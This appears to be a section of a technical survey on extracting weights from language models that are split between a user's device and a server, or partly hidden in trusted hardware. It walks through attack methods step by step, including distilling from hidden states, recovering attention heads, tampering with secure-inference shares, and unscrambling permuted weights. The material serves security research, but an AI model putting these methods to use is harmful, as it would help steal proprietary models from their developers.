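The smallest head is the input embedding table. The device looks up the row for each token and sends the rows to the server. If the table sits in ordinary memory, the device's owner can copy it. LLaMA 65B's table has 32,000 rows and takes up about 524 MB in 16-bit precision.

Putting the table in a trusted execution environment that accepts tokens and returns rows would hardly help, because each lookup returns a complete row. A user who looks up every token once gets an exact copy of the table, and for LLaMA 65B that takes only 32 prompts of 1,000 tokens each. To keep the table secret, the environment would have to encrypt the rows so that only the server could read them.

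Anyone who has the table can also turn rows back into text. Suppose a table has three tokens, and rounding or deliberate noise has changed one of its rows to (0.9, 1.8) on the way to the server:

| Token | Row | Distance from (0.9, 1.8) |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (2, 0) | 2.11 |
| dog | (1, 2) | 0.22 |
| sun | (−1, 1) | 2.06 |

The nearest row belongs to "dog". *What Does the Server See?* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same search as the last step of an attack on users' text, but compares the angles between vectors instead of the distances. The server has the table too, so a head that consists only of the table gives the user no real privacy from the server. If every customer gets the same table, a customer who intercepts another's unencrypted traffic could also read it.

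A head can also include some of the middle layers. The device's owner can still copy these layers' weights from memory, but if a protected area hides the weights, looking up every token no longer works. Attention makes each output depend on the earlier tokens, and a vocabulary of 32,000 allows about a billion two-token prompts and 33 trillion three-token prompts. Only the first position remains easy to copy, because no other token comes before it.

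The more layers the user's device runs, the more of the model the user gets. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Cunningham, 2026) describes a working system that splits two open models between a home computer and a rented server. The home computer runs the embedding table, the final layer, and the first two and last two of the layers between them. The table below compares the device's share of each model with the share it would hold of LLaMA 65B if only the two outermost matrices moved to the device. For Cunningham's system, the share is the memory used on the device divided by the approximate size of the whole model in 16-bit precision.

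| Model | Middle layers on the device | Device's share of the model |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | none | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 4 of 32 | about 14% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 4 of 40 | about 20% |

NeMo's share is larger partly because its vocabulary has 131,000 tokens. If its embedding table and final layer are separate matrices, they account for about 2.7 of the 4.9 GB on the device.

Cunningham recommends running more layers on the device, because this makes it harder for the server to recover the user's text. In one suggested arrangement, the device would run ten of Mistral 7B's 32 middle layers, which would slow the system by about 10 to 15%. For an open model, the slowdown is the only drawback. A company with secret weights would also be giving every customer nearly a third of its model's middle layers.

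### The last layers on the device

The smallest tail is the final layer, W. Carlini and colleagues could recover W only up to the unknown matrix G, but a device that stores W has the real matrix. They considered how an outsider might remove G by using the fact that companies often store weights in only 4 or 8 bits. In principle, only one choice of G would turn the recovered matrix into weights that fit that format. Finding it is NP-hard in general, though particular cases could be easier. The device's owner can skip this problem and combine W with other layers from the same model without first working out how they are rotated.

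The owner can also compare each new version of W with the previous one. Carlini and colleagues suggest that changes in the final layer, or the lack of them, could reveal how a provider's fine-tuning service works.

Besides W, the device receives a hidden state for each new token. With h = 4,096 and 16-bit numbers, a hidden state takes up 65,536 bits, about 4,000 times the maximum of 16.6 bits that a sampled token can carry. In Cunningham's Mistral 7B system, about 8 KB per token crosses the connection in each direction.

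By the counting argument in the section on proofs, 7 billion 16-bit weights contain as many bits as about 1.7 million hidden states or 6.7 billion sampled tokens. At the 8.3 tokens per second that Cunningham measured with ordinary decoding, collecting the hidden states would take less than two and a half days. The 1.7 million figure is a lower limit, because the numbers in a hidden state are related to each other and some of their bits are rounding noise. Having enough bits also doesn't provide a way to calculate the weights.

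The device may receive more hidden states than the reply has tokens. *From Prompts to Responses* (Gu, Ye and Liu, 2026) describes a design in which the body also returns hidden states for the prompt. A prompt of 100 tokens and a reply of 50 would produce 149 hidden states. If the tail is only the final layer, the server can send just the last of the prompt's hidden states, which the device uses to draw the first token of the reply. If the tail includes middle layers, the device needs the hidden states for all earlier positions to compute attention in those layers.

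With W and a hidden state, the device can calculate every logit, so limits on logprobs and logit bias no longer matter. This also makes it cheaper to recover hidden instructions that the company adds on the server. For a model with h = 4,096, training the inverter that Nazir and colleagues designed would take about 131 billion logprobs through an API. A device with the tail would instead need 32 million hidden states, which it would receive over 2 million replies of 16 tokens each. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the replies would cost about $320, not counting the prompts. The inverter would receive the same kind of information as it did in the tests on open models.

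A trusted execution environment could hide W, but the company would also have to restrict its output. If the environment returned full logits, the user could recover W up to G from slightly more than h outputs, without using logit bias. The environment would have to return only the sampled token, and the server would have to encrypt the hidden states it sends to the environment.

### Training a student on hidden states

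The owner can use the hidden states to train a copy. If gₜ is the teacher's hidden state at position t and sₜ is the student's, one possible loss is

L_hidden = (1/T) · Σₜ ‖A·sₜ − gₜ‖².

During training, the student learns the matrix A, which converts its hidden state to the teacher's width, so the two models don't need the same design. The student can then use the stolen W as its own final layer.

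Suppose the toy model's hidden state is (1, 2) and the student's, after conversion, is (1, 1.5). The loss is 0.25, and training raises only the second number. The student's logits are 1, 1.5, 2.5 and −0.5, and the toy model's are 1, 2, 3 and −1, so correcting that one number corrects three logits. Training on a sampled token C would only make the student more likely to produce C.

Tamber and colleagues trained their copies of embedding services in a similar way, but with one vector for each passage instead of one for each token. They also point to DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT trained to match BERT's hidden states as well as its probabilities. DistilBERT's developers had access to all of BERT, while a user whose device runs part of a split model sees hidden states only where the model is split.

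If the tail is only the final layer, these hidden states contain no information about the next token beyond what the full logits show. In the mathematics experiment by Nie and colleagues, adding logits to the worked solutions brought no clear improvement, so hidden states would probably add little for someone copying a narrow skill from written solutions. They could still help someone who wants to match the teacher's probabilities closely. A longer tail would expose hidden states from earlier in the model, which may contain information that the logits don't reflect.

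### Models that use one matrix at both ends

If a model uses the same matrix for its input table and its final layer, as Qwen3-0.6B does, putting either one on the device reveals both. A company might put only the input table on the device, expecting to keep the final layer secret, and still give away W.

An attacker who knows W can also compute hidden states from ordinary API outputs, without having the tail, if the API returns enough logprobs. In the toy model, the rows of W for A, B and C are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and their logprobs are −2.42, −1.42 and −0.42. C's logprob minus B's gives the first number in the hidden state, 1, and C's minus A's gives the second, 2, so the hidden state is (1, 2). For a real model, the attacker would need at least h + 1 logprobs for each hidden state, which is 1,025 for Qwen3-0.6B, and some APIs return only 20.

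Using one matrix for both the input table and the final layer exposes more of the model even without a split. An outsider who recovers the final layer through an API also gets the input table, up to the same matrix G. If the table and the final layer use separate matrices, the API attack reveals nothing directly about the table. This mostly affects small models, at least in the Qwen3 family. A company also has less reason to split a small model, because a phone or laptop may be able to run all of it.

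### Both ends on the device

A device that runs both the first and last layers can send any vectors it likes into the layers in between and read the vectors that come out. This removes one of the five obstacles to exact extraction, because inputs no longer have to be tokens. Imprecise outputs also become less of an obstacle. The model's smooth activations, architecture and size remain obstacles.

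The device can now measure slopes as in the attacks on small networks, by changing one input number at a time. With h = 4,096 and a single input vector, 4,097 queries give all 16.8 million slopes at that point, apart from rounding. A customer who trains the split model on private data may not need to measure them. Training the head requires information about how changes in the body's input affect the loss, which the server may send back as gradients. But even exact gradients may not be enough, as the attack by Biswas and colleagues on deep ReLU networks showed.

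Sending only one vector also simplifies attention. Each attention head has no other position to attend to, so it gives that vector a weight of 100%, and the head's output depends linearly on its input. This happens in every layer, so the whole body acts like a deep feed-forward network with normalisation and residual connections. An attacker could study that network first and then add a second vector to study attention.

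*Provably Learning Attention with Queries* shows how a second vector reveals the weights of a single attention head. Suppose each position in the text has only one number. The head's first weight, w, sets the attention scores, and its second, v, multiplies each input to give its value.

1. The attacker sends the number 1 on its own. Attention has no effect, and the output is v. If the output is 2, v is 2.
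2. The attacker sends 2 followed by 1. The values are 4 and 2, and the head returns a weighted average of them. If the output is 3.5, the first position has a weight of 75% and the second has 25%.
3. Softmax makes the ratio of the two weights, 3 to 1, equal to e raised to the difference between their scores. Each score is an input times w times the last input, so the scores are 2w and w. Their difference is w, which is therefore ln 3, or about 1.1.

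For vectors of d numbers, *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* recovers all the weights with d + d² such queries. A head in a real model usually works with far fewer numbers than the hidden state, for example 128 instead of 4,096. The number of queries then grows in proportion to 128 × 4,096 rather than 4,096².

A real attention layer adds up the outputs of many heads. To separate them, *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* repeats one of the inputs. Suppose the layer also has a second head with w = 0 and v = 4. The input 1 on its own now returns 6. The attacker then sends 2 followed by m copies of 1, and the table shows how far the output rises above 6:

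| Copies (m) | Part due to head 1 | Part due to head 2 | Total the attacker sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 3.50 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.33 | 2.53 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 1.66 |

Each head's part is c·r/(m + r), where r is e^w and c is v times the difference between the two inputs. The parts shrink at different rates, so the attacker can calculate r and c for both heads from the four totals. With longer vectors, the attacker also has to work out which results belong to the same head. They do this by sending sums of earlier vectors, because only results from the same head add up correctly.

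For a layer with H heads and vectors of d numbers, the method takes 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries. In its largest test, it used 524,273 queries to recover a layer with 8 heads, vectors of 128 numbers and about 132,000 parameters. A layer with 32 heads and vectors of 4,096 numbers would need about 2.1 billion queries of up to 65 vectors each. These counts assume that each query returns one number, so an attacker who receives 4,096 numbers per query might need fewer queries. The method also assumes that the copies get identical attention scores, but language models usually treat the same token differently at different positions.

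### How much precision the attack needs

The successful tests used outputs with 180 digits. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* also tested the method with outputs rounded to ordinary 64-bit numbers. With vectors of only three numbers, it then succeeded in 99 of 100 runs for two heads, 1 of 100 for four heads and none for eight. The hidden states in Cunningham's system have 16 bits per number, which is probably far too few for this method.

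The single-head method tolerates more error, but its guarantee still requires very precise outputs. With h = 4,096 and fairly favourable assumptions about the size of the weights, the outputs must be accurate to about a billionth to guarantee a total error below 0.1 in the recovered attention matrix. Near the values the attacker would measure, 16-bit numbers are about 8 millionths apart. The method might work with less precision than its guarantee requires, and a server could return more precise numbers, but the extra digits would add little if the model itself calculates in 16 bits.

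### The obstacles that remain

The attention methods still work when one feed-forward block follows the attention layer. The attacker sends a set of vectors, sends the same vectors with their signs reversed, and subtracts the second output from the first. Reversing the signs leaves the attention weights unchanged, because each score multiplies two input vectors. It changes the input to each ReLU neuron from u to −u, and ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) is always u. For example, if u is −3, the two outputs are 0 and 3, and subtracting them gives −3. The subtraction therefore cancels the effect of ReLU and leaves the attention layer's output multiplied by fixed weights.

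The smooth activations GELU and SiLU have the same property, so they wouldn't prevent this step in a simple feed-forward block. But many current models, including LLaMA and Qwen3, multiply two signals inside each feed-forward block. Reversing the signs reverses both signals, so the subtraction no longer gives a linear result.

A larger problem is that the proofs cover only a single attention layer or a one-layer transformer whose output the attacker sees directly. In Cunningham's arrangement for Mistral 7B, the server runs 28 middle layers, and the device sees only what goes into the first and comes out of the last. The proofs don't show how to recover any one of those layers from that input and output.

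The owner could instead keep the head and tail they already have and train a new body to turn the same input vectors into the same output vectors, without recovering the original body's weights. The new body could have a different number of layers, and it would learn to use the original model's coordinates directly. This is a kind of distillation, so it avoids the problems of exact extraction, but the copy may not match the original on unusual inputs.

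A company can try to block inputs that don't come from real text. If the head is only the embedding table, the server can check that every vector is an exact row. This limits an attacker to discrete inputs again, but it also shows the server every token the user wrote. If the head includes middle layers, the server would have to find a text that produces the vectors it received. Fan and colleagues do this with 2,000 optimisation steps per prompt, which would be a lot of computation to repeat for every request. Noise that users add to protect their text would make the check less reliable. So the server can block artificial inputs more easily when it can read what its customers write.

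### What the company can no longer monitor or control

A company that splits its model with users' devices may still be able to read its customers' text and search it for signs of copying. The split is supposed to prevent the company from reading that text, which would also prevent the search. But Fan and colleagues recover nearly all of users' prompts when they assume that the server knows all the weights in the head, as a company that built the whole model would.

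Cunningham proposes that customers train their own layers further, so that the server no longer has those layers' current weights. That would make monitoring harder, although some methods don't require the text. Liu and colleagues' detector compares sets of vectors, so a company might be able to use it on hidden states. The company would still know how many requests each account sends, where they come from and who pays for them.

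When the tail runs on the device, the server also can't apply antidistillation sampling, shared randomness or most watermarks, because they change how tokens are drawn and the device now draws them. The company can't rely on the customer's software to apply a defence against the customer. The server could still alter the hidden states before sending them, but doing this to change one token's logit can change others too. In the toy model, raising B's logit by changing the second number also raises C's and lowers D's.

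The device would also see a reasoning model's intermediate steps. It has to draw each token before the model can continue, including the reasoning tokens that companies normally hide. The mathematics experiment suggests that exposing the reasoning could help a copier more than exposing W. The company could generate the reasoning entirely on the server and use the device only for the final answer, but the server would then have the reasoning as text, which usually reveals much about the user's question.

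### How much the outer layers are worth

Fan and colleagues list protecting the model among the advantages of splitting it, because most of the weights and the architecture stay on the server. They compare split models partly with models that run entirely on the user's device, and splitting a model does reveal less than handing over the whole model.

The outer layers are also of little use alone, since neither an embedding table nor a final layer can generate text by itself. Gu and colleagues warn that even replacing the body with a simple layer during part of training can harm the model's performance. Carlini and colleagues describe the final layer as a relatively small part of the model. They leave open whether attacks like theirs threaten developers more than distillation through an ordinary API does.

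Outsiders may already be able to recover the final layer up to G if the API offers logit bias, so moving that layer to the device adds less risk than it first appears. This argument is weaker for companies whose APIs return only text, and it doesn't cover the input table unless the model uses the same matrix for the input table and the final layer.

These arguments are convincing for a very large model that keeps only its embedding table on the device. The company reveals less than 1% of the weights, and the server still samples every token and can reject vectors that aren't in the table. The arguments are less convincing for small models, where the table may be a quarter of the weights, and for designs that move several middle layers to the device.

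The main risk of putting the last layers on the device is that the customer sees every hidden state needed to generate a reply and controls how the device samples each token. If the model reasons before answering, the customer sees the reasoning too. Counting weights also misses this risk, because the final layer alone gives the customer this access and holds few of a large model's weights. Cunningham's system doesn't have to protect its weights from the customer, because anyone can already download both Mistral models.

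## Attacks by the device's owner on split and partly hidden models

Researchers have tested what a device's owner can recover from several setups that resemble a split language model, mostly using image classifiers or small language models. How well the attacks worked depended largely on whether the hidden part came from a public model and how closely the owner could observe or change the inputs to that part.

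### When only the last layer is secret

A company can build a text classifier cheaply by taking a public encoder such as BERT, which turns a text into a list of numbers, and adding one layer of its own. Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021) attacked such classifiers in *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models*. Their attacker can send texts to the classifier and see the probability of each class, and can use the public encoder to calculate the numbers that enter the company's secret layer. A user whose device runs everything except the last layer is in the same position.

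Suppose the encoder returns two numbers, y₁ and y₂, and the classifier decides whether a review is positive or negative. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is then w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + b, where w₁, w₂ and b come from the secret layer. The attacker sends three reviews:

| Encoder's output | Probability of "positive" | Log ratio | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 81.8% | 1.5 | w₁ + w₂ + b = 1.5 |
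| (2, 1) | 97.1% | 3.5 | 2w₁ + w₂ + b = 3.5 |
| (1, 3) | 37.8% | −0.5 | w₁ + 3w₂ + b = −0.5 |

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives w₁ = 2. Subtracting the first from the third gives 2w₂ = −2, so w₂ = −1 and b = 0.5.

As in the 2016 attack on logistic regression, the attacker needs one more equation than there are inputs to the layer. In that attack the attacker chose the numbers, but knowing them is enough. With more than two classes, the attacker subtracts the first class's logprob from each of the others and solves

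(b, A)·Y = D,

where each column of Y holds a 1 followed by the encoder's output for one text, and each column of D holds the differences in logprobs for that text. The solution gives every class's weights relative to those of the first class, which is enough to reproduce the probabilities.

Carlini and colleagues describe their own method for recovering a final layer as quite similar. But an attacker who has the encoder also knows the hidden states, so no unknown matrix G remains.

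When the company had left BERT unchanged, 769 queries were enough to copy a film-review classifier built on the standard version, which has 768 outputs. The copy agreed with the original on every test input. Copying a classifier for a harder task, deciding how two sentences relate, took about twice as many queries as BERT has outputs.

But leaving the encoder unchanged also makes for a poor classifier. Training BERT together with the last layer raised accuracy from 75% to 91% on film reviews and from 43% to 83% on pairs of sentences. It also made the attack less accurate, because the public encoder's outputs now only approximated those of the trained encoder. The copy agreed with the film-review classifier on 83% of inputs after 1,821 queries, but with the sentence-pair classifier on only 44% after 3,456 queries, where random guessing would match about a third.

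To improve on this, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues first trained a copy on the classifier's answers, as Krishna and colleagues had done. Without further queries, they then used the copy's encoder to set up the equations and replaced the copy's last layer with the solution. They tested this on 18 combinations of model and task, with a tenth as many queries as the original had training examples. Replacing the layer improved accuracy in nearly all of them, by at most 3 percentage points. With only one or two thousand queries, training alone usually did better.

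The attack is also hard to detect. Ordinary film reviews worked better than random strings, and about 1,500 of them were enough for most of the gain, so a detector for unusual mixtures of requests would have little to flag.

*Gecko* (2026) proposes a private image-recognition service with a similar design, a public encoder followed by one private layer. In the paper's test, an attacker trained copies on the service's answers to 6,400 queries. The original model was 95.5% accurate. A copy with all its weights trained reached 85.7%, but one that kept the exact public encoder and trained only the last layer reached 55.8%. The second attack had better information but probably used it badly. If the private layer is linear and the attacker can calculate its inputs, solving linear equations for its weights should work much better than training.

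### When the client can change hidden values

Secure inference protocols aim to hide a customer's data from the company and the company's weights from the customer. In one common kind, the customer encrypts the input so that the server can do the linear calculations without decrypting it. ReLU is difficult to calculate on encrypted values, so the two sides do it together. If a hidden value is 5, the server might subtract a random 12 and let the customer decrypt the result, −7. The server keeps the 12, and neither side can work out the 5 alone. They then enter their two numbers, called shares, into a joint calculation of ReLU.

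Many of these protocols assume that both sides follow the rules. A dishonest customer can enter −4 instead of −7, which raises the hidden value from 5 to 8. The customer still doesn't know the value, and the server can't detect the change.

In *Muse* (2021), Lehmkuhl and colleagues extracted a server's whole model. Their attack shifts the hidden values so that the network becomes a system of linear equations, according to *SEEK* (Chen and Fan, 2022). For example, the attacker can add 1,000 before a ReLU and subtract 1,000 after it, so that negative numbers pass through unchanged. The attacker then doesn't have to search for the points where neurons switch on or off, a search that took most of the queries in the attacks on small networks.

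Chen and Fan compared the cost of these attacks with that of earlier ones that only send inputs and read outputs:

| Attack | What the service returns | Deepest network | Queries per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | Logits | 2 layers | about 10 |
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | Logits | 4 layers | about 200 |
| *Muse* | Logits | 10 layers | 1/n |
| *SEEK* | Label only | No limit | about 50 |

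They don't define n, but it is presumably the number of classes, since each query returns one logit per class. With ten classes, the *Muse* attack would then need one query for every ten parameters, a hundredth as many as Jagielski and colleagues needed.

Chen and Fan's own attack works even if the service returns only a label:

1. The client shifts values near the end of the network until two classes are tied for first place. Almost any further change to the scores would now break the tie.
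2. The client picks a hidden value to measure. Suppose it is −3, so ReLU turns it into 0. Adding 2 to it changes nothing, but adding more than 3 makes the output positive and breaks the tie. The client finds the limit of 3 by repeatedly halving an interval.
3. If the hidden value is 4, the client instead subtracts an amount before ReLU and adds the same amount back afterwards. The two changes cancel out until the amount exceeds 4.
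4. To measure weights, the client uses large negative shifts to set all of a layer's inputs to zero. The values that come out are the biases. The client then sets one input to a known number, and the change in each output gives one weight.

On ResNet-18, an image network with 11.7 million parameters, the attack took 45.8 queries per parameter, or about 536 million for the whole network. The average error was about 0.004% for weights and smaller for biases. Each layer's result is independent of the others, so errors don't grow from layer to layer as they did in the 2020 attack on ReLU networks. The client also recovers the actual weights of the middle layers, in their original order and scale, because the protocol lets it address each neuron separately.

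*Muse* proposes fixing this with a protocol that stays secure when the client cheats. Later protocols of this type, including the one in *SIMC* by Chandran, Gupta and colleagues, are more efficient. They authenticate the shares, so a client can't secretly replace −7 with −4. Chen and Fan also mention methods in which the client never handles intermediate values. Shuffling the neurons before each joint calculation only makes the attack harder by a constant factor.

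A split language model without such encryption gives its user less control, since the user can change hidden states only where the model is split. But anyone who protects such a model with a secure inference protocol should choose one designed to withstand dishonest clients. Smooth activations may not help. Chen and Fan expect their method to work with swish, also called SiLU, which many language models use, because large shifts can push its input into a range where the function is almost a straight line, but they didn't test this.

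### When the server returns only gradients

In split federated learning, several organisations train a split model together without sharing their data. Each participant's device runs the first layers and sends the results to a server, which runs the rest. The server compares the output with the correct label and sends back gradients, which show how the device's layers should change. Participants regularly average their copies of the first layers. The server can refuse to return predictions during training, which blocks ordinary extraction attacks.

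Li, Rakin and colleagues (2023), in *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning*, tested whether a dishonest participant could still copy the server's layers. Their attacker has the first layers' weights and knows the architecture of the rest. They tried five attacks, including these three:

- **Crafted images.** The attacker starts with random noise and uses the gradients to change it until the server's layers confidently assign it to a chosen class. The attacker then trains replacement layers on many such images.
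- **Matching gradients.** The attacker sends images from a similar data set with every possible label and trains replacement layers to return the same gradients.
- **Real training images.** The attacker keeps the device's layers and trains the missing ones on a small part of the original training data, without using the gradients at all.

The target was VGG-11, an 11-layer image network that sorted small pictures into ten classes with 91.9% accuracy. The table shows the accuracy of the copies when participants were adapting a finished model to their data. The last column shows the accuracy for an attacker who had the same 1,000 training images but none of the device's layers.

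| Layers on the server | Crafted images | Matching gradients | 1,000 real images | 1,000 real images, no layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 11 | 91.6% | 92.0% | 92.1% | 49.6% |
| 5 of 11 | 83.5% | 80.3% | 90.8% | 49.6% |
| 8 of 11 | 35.5% | 12.5% | 70.3% | 49.6% |

The layers on the device helped the attacker more than the gradients did. With six layers and 1,000 images, the attacker's copy came within about a percentage point of the original's accuracy, compared with a copy that was right only half the time when trained on the same images without the layers. Even three layers raised accuracy by about 20 points. The first layers had already learned to pick out useful features, so the attacker needed only enough data to learn how to combine them.

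Gradients were less useful when participants trained the model from scratch, because the server's layers kept changing and old gradients no longer matched them. The gradient-matching attack reached only 53.1% with two layers on the server. The attack with crafted images reached 86.0% with two layers and 35.6% with five, although the paper's text at one point gives about 86% for five. The attack with real images, which doesn't depend on gradients, still reached 89.9% with five layers.

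The server's layers were harder to copy when the task was harder. With 100 classes instead of ten, the copy was more than 20 points less accurate than the original. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of pictures, the copy of a different network was 10 points less accurate than the original, even though the server held just two layers. A large language model handles far more varied tasks than these classifiers, so 1,000 examples would probably restore much less of its performance.

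A commercial language model would be easier to attack in one respect, because customers pay for its answers and the company can't withhold them. When Li and colleagues let the attacker see predictions, older extraction methods worked well even with most of the layers on the server.

Keeping more layers on the server protects the model, but it also makes it easier for the server to reconstruct the participants' pictures. Li and colleagues also tried defending the model by penalising large weights in the device's layers during training, so that these layers reveal less. The copies became less accurate, but so did the original, whose accuracy fell to 90.4% at the weakest setting. *UnSplit* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2021) shows that the server can also build a working copy of the device's layers, even if it knows only their architecture.

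*Split HE* (2022) reverses the usual division of the model by giving the client the middle layers unencrypted and keeping the first and last layers on the server. In its security test, the attacker trains new first and last layers to fit the middle ones. This division would be an odd choice for a company with a secret language model, since it would give away most of the weights.

### How a public model fills in the hidden part

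Some companies put the whole model on the user's device and protect part of it with a trusted execution environment. Running the whole model inside that environment can make it up to 50 times slower, so designers protect only a few layers and run the rest on the device's ordinary graphics chip. They assume that the exposed layers reveal little more than the model's answers do.

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, tested this assumption on image classifiers. Their attacker can read everything outside the protected area but nothing inside it, and sees only the label that the model chooses. The attacker also has a public model with the same architecture, because developers usually start from a public model and train it further on private data. The attack has three steps:

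1. The attacker works out which public model the protected one resembles and downloads it.
2. The attacker copies the exposed weights into the public model, replacing the corresponding ones.
3. The attacker queries the protected model with a few examples, fewer than 1% of the number in its training set, and trains the combined model on the labels.

The public model helps the attacker because further training changes most of its weights only slightly. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights in turn. In the public version these are 3 and 2, so the network multiplies by 6. Private training changes them to 3.4 and 2.1, which gives 7.14. If the protected area hides only the second weight, the attacker can combine the exposed 3.4 with the public 2 to get 6.8, which is within 5% of the right answer. A few queries can correct the rest. Without the public model, the attacker would have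 to find the hidden weight from scratch, and in a real layer that means finding millions of weights at once.

Zhang and colleagues tested one example of each of five designs and added a sixth design of their own, TEESlice. The third column gives the copy's accuracy for ResNet-18 on pictures in 100 classes. The last column compares the copies' accuracy with that of copies of a fully hidden model, averaged over 12 combinations of network and data.

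| Design | What the protected area hides | Copy's accuracy | Average, relative to hiding everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Nothing | 81.6% | 4.28 |
| ShadowNet | ReLU layers, with the other weights scrambled | 78.5% | 4.28 |
| Serdab | First four layers | 78.0% | 4.03 |
| DarkneTZ | Last layer | 70.1% | 3.92 |
| Magnitude | ReLU layers and the largest 1% of weights | 74.8% | 3.91 |
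| SOTER | A random 20% of layers, with the others rescaled | 79.3% | 3.76 |
| TEESlice | Everything trained on private data | 10.9% | 1.23 |
| Full protection | Everything | 15.4% | 1.00 |

The five existing designs gave little protection. Hiding the last layer of ResNet-18 lowered the attacker's accuracy by about 11 points, and hiding the first four layers lowered it by less than 4 points. ShadowNet gave no more protection on average than leaving the model open, because the attacker could use the public model to recover 95% of the scrambled weights.

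The comparison depends on the attacker being limited to few queries. The attacker facing full protection also starts from the public model, and does badly mainly because it has fewer than 500 labelled pictures from which to learn 100 classes. With more queries, that attacker would catch up. A company that runs its model on a server can limit queries, but a model that runs entirely on the user's device will answer as many as the user likes unless the protected area counts them and enforces a limit.

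### How much has to stay hidden

A designer can defend against these attacks by hiding more layers, but Zhang and colleagues found no rule for deciding in advance how many to hide. They measured how much of each network the protected area had to run before an attack did no better than it would against a fully hidden model. For AlexNet, an older image network, they hid layers starting from the output. They had to hide the entire network on two sets of pictures, but only the layers that do 39% of the computation on two others. The network was the same in all four cases, so the amount that had to be hidden depended on the private data.

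The TEESlice researchers trace the weakness of earlier designs to the order in which developers work. If a company trains the whole model on its private data before dividing it, every layer retains some information from that data. TEESlice divides the model first. It leaves a public model unchanged on the graphics chip, adds small private pieces in the protected area, and trains only those, so the exposed weights are all already public. This needed less than a tenth of the protected computation of the earlier designs, with no loss of accuracy. Attackers' copies were still 23% more accurate on average than copies of fully hidden models, so the protection wasn't quite complete.

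The principle carries over to language models that developers adapt with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additions called adapters. A company can put all the adapters in the protected area, but the device then has to pass data in and out of it at every layer, which is slow. *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring which adapters would help a thief most and protecting only those. This brings back the problem of choosing which parts of the model to hide, though the parts are now smaller.

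*SecureInfer* (2025) argues that designers have chosen which layers to hide using rough rules, such as a layer's depth or the size of its weights, that suit image networks because these process a picture in fairly distinct stages. Such rules are a poor guide for language models, where sensitive information is spread over many layers and attention heads, so hiding a few layers at one end may leave much of it exposed.

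None of this helps a company whose base model is secret. TEESlice and protected adapters only keep an addition to a public model private, and here the base would be the valuable part. But such a company is less exposed to the attack, because an outsider has no close guess for the hidden layers and would have to train them from scratch, as in the experiments by Li and colleagues. The company would lose this advantage if it had openly released an earlier version of the same model.

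### Scrambled weights

Designers can also scramble the exposed weights. The graphics chip multiplies by the scrambled matrix, and the protected area unscrambles the result with a secret key. Apart from unscrambling, the protected area runs only the operations that aren't matrix multiplications, which make up less than 8% of a language model's computation. To keep the unscrambling fast, most schemes only reorder the columns of the matrix or multiply each column by a secret number.

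Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Arrows*, showed that neither operation hides the direction in which a column points. Suppose a public model has a matrix with the columns A = (4, 3), B = (0, 5) and C = (5, −1). Private training changes them slightly, to (4.1, 3.0), (0.1, 5.0) and (5.0, −0.9). The company then reorders these columns and multiplies them by 2, 0.5 and 3. The attacker sees only the scrambled columns and calculates the cosine of the angle between each of them and each public column:

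| Scrambled column | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 10) | 0.62 | **1.00** | −0.18 |
| (2.5, −0.45) | 0.68 | −0.18 | **1.00** |
| (12.3, 9) | **1.00** | 0.59 | 0.68 |

A cosine of 1 marks a matching pair of columns, so the original order was third, first, second. To undo the scaling, the attacker rescales each column to the length of its public counterpart. The third column becomes (4.04, 2.95), close to the true (4.1, 3.0), and a little training on the model's answers corrects the remaining error.

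Real models are even easier to match than the one in this example. Wang and colleagues compared the columns of three privately trained models with those of the public models they came from. The average cosine between a column and its original was 0.9994, an angle of about 2 degrees. For the next closest column, the cosine was 0.20, or about 78 degrees. Each column contains hundreds of numbers, so two unrelated columns almost never point the same way by chance.

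The tests covered BERT, two sizes of GPT-2 and an image model, with five scrambling schemes. The attacker had less than 1% of the training data. On average, the copies were 1.67 times as accurate as copies of a fully hidden model, compared with 1.70 times for copies of a completely unprotected model, so scrambling made almost no difference. The largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, but larger models have longer columns and should be no harder to match.

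To fix this, Wang and colleagues add a multiple of a secret vector to every column. If the secret vector is (−6, 8), the private column (4.1, 3.0) becomes (−1.9, 11), which points much closer to B than to A. The protected area can undo this with little computation. For the input (1, 2), the graphics chip returns −1.9 + 22 = 20.1, and the protected area subtracts the secret vector's contribution, −6 + 16 = 10, to get the correct result, 10.1. With this change, the attack did only about 10% better than against a fully hidden model, and the system ran 2.83 times as fast as one that hides everything.

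The repair may be weaker than Wang and colleagues suggest. They argue that breaking it amounts to solving learning with errors, a problem cryptographers believe to be hard. But that belief applies to equations with random coefficients, and a trained model's weights aren't random. Every scrambled column also contains the same secret vector, so an attacker might be able to estimate that vector from what the columns have in common and remove it.

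In *LoRO*, Xiong, Sun and colleagues report a statistical weakness in earlier fast protection methods and an attack that exploits it. Their own method covers the weights with a dense mask, built from small matrices so that the protected area can remove it quickly. In their tests, the masked model took 1.49 times as long to answer as an unprotected one, while a model that ran entirely in the protected area took 112 times as long.

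*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes an attack on a shortcut used to mask a language model's secrets. Generating fresh random noise for every calculation takes a lot of computation, so some designs prepare a fixed set of secret noise vectors in advance and mix them. The mixed noise can vary in no more directions than there are vectors in the set. An attacker who collects enough masked data can in principle find those directions, much as Carlini and colleagues found the hidden dimension from a model's logits.

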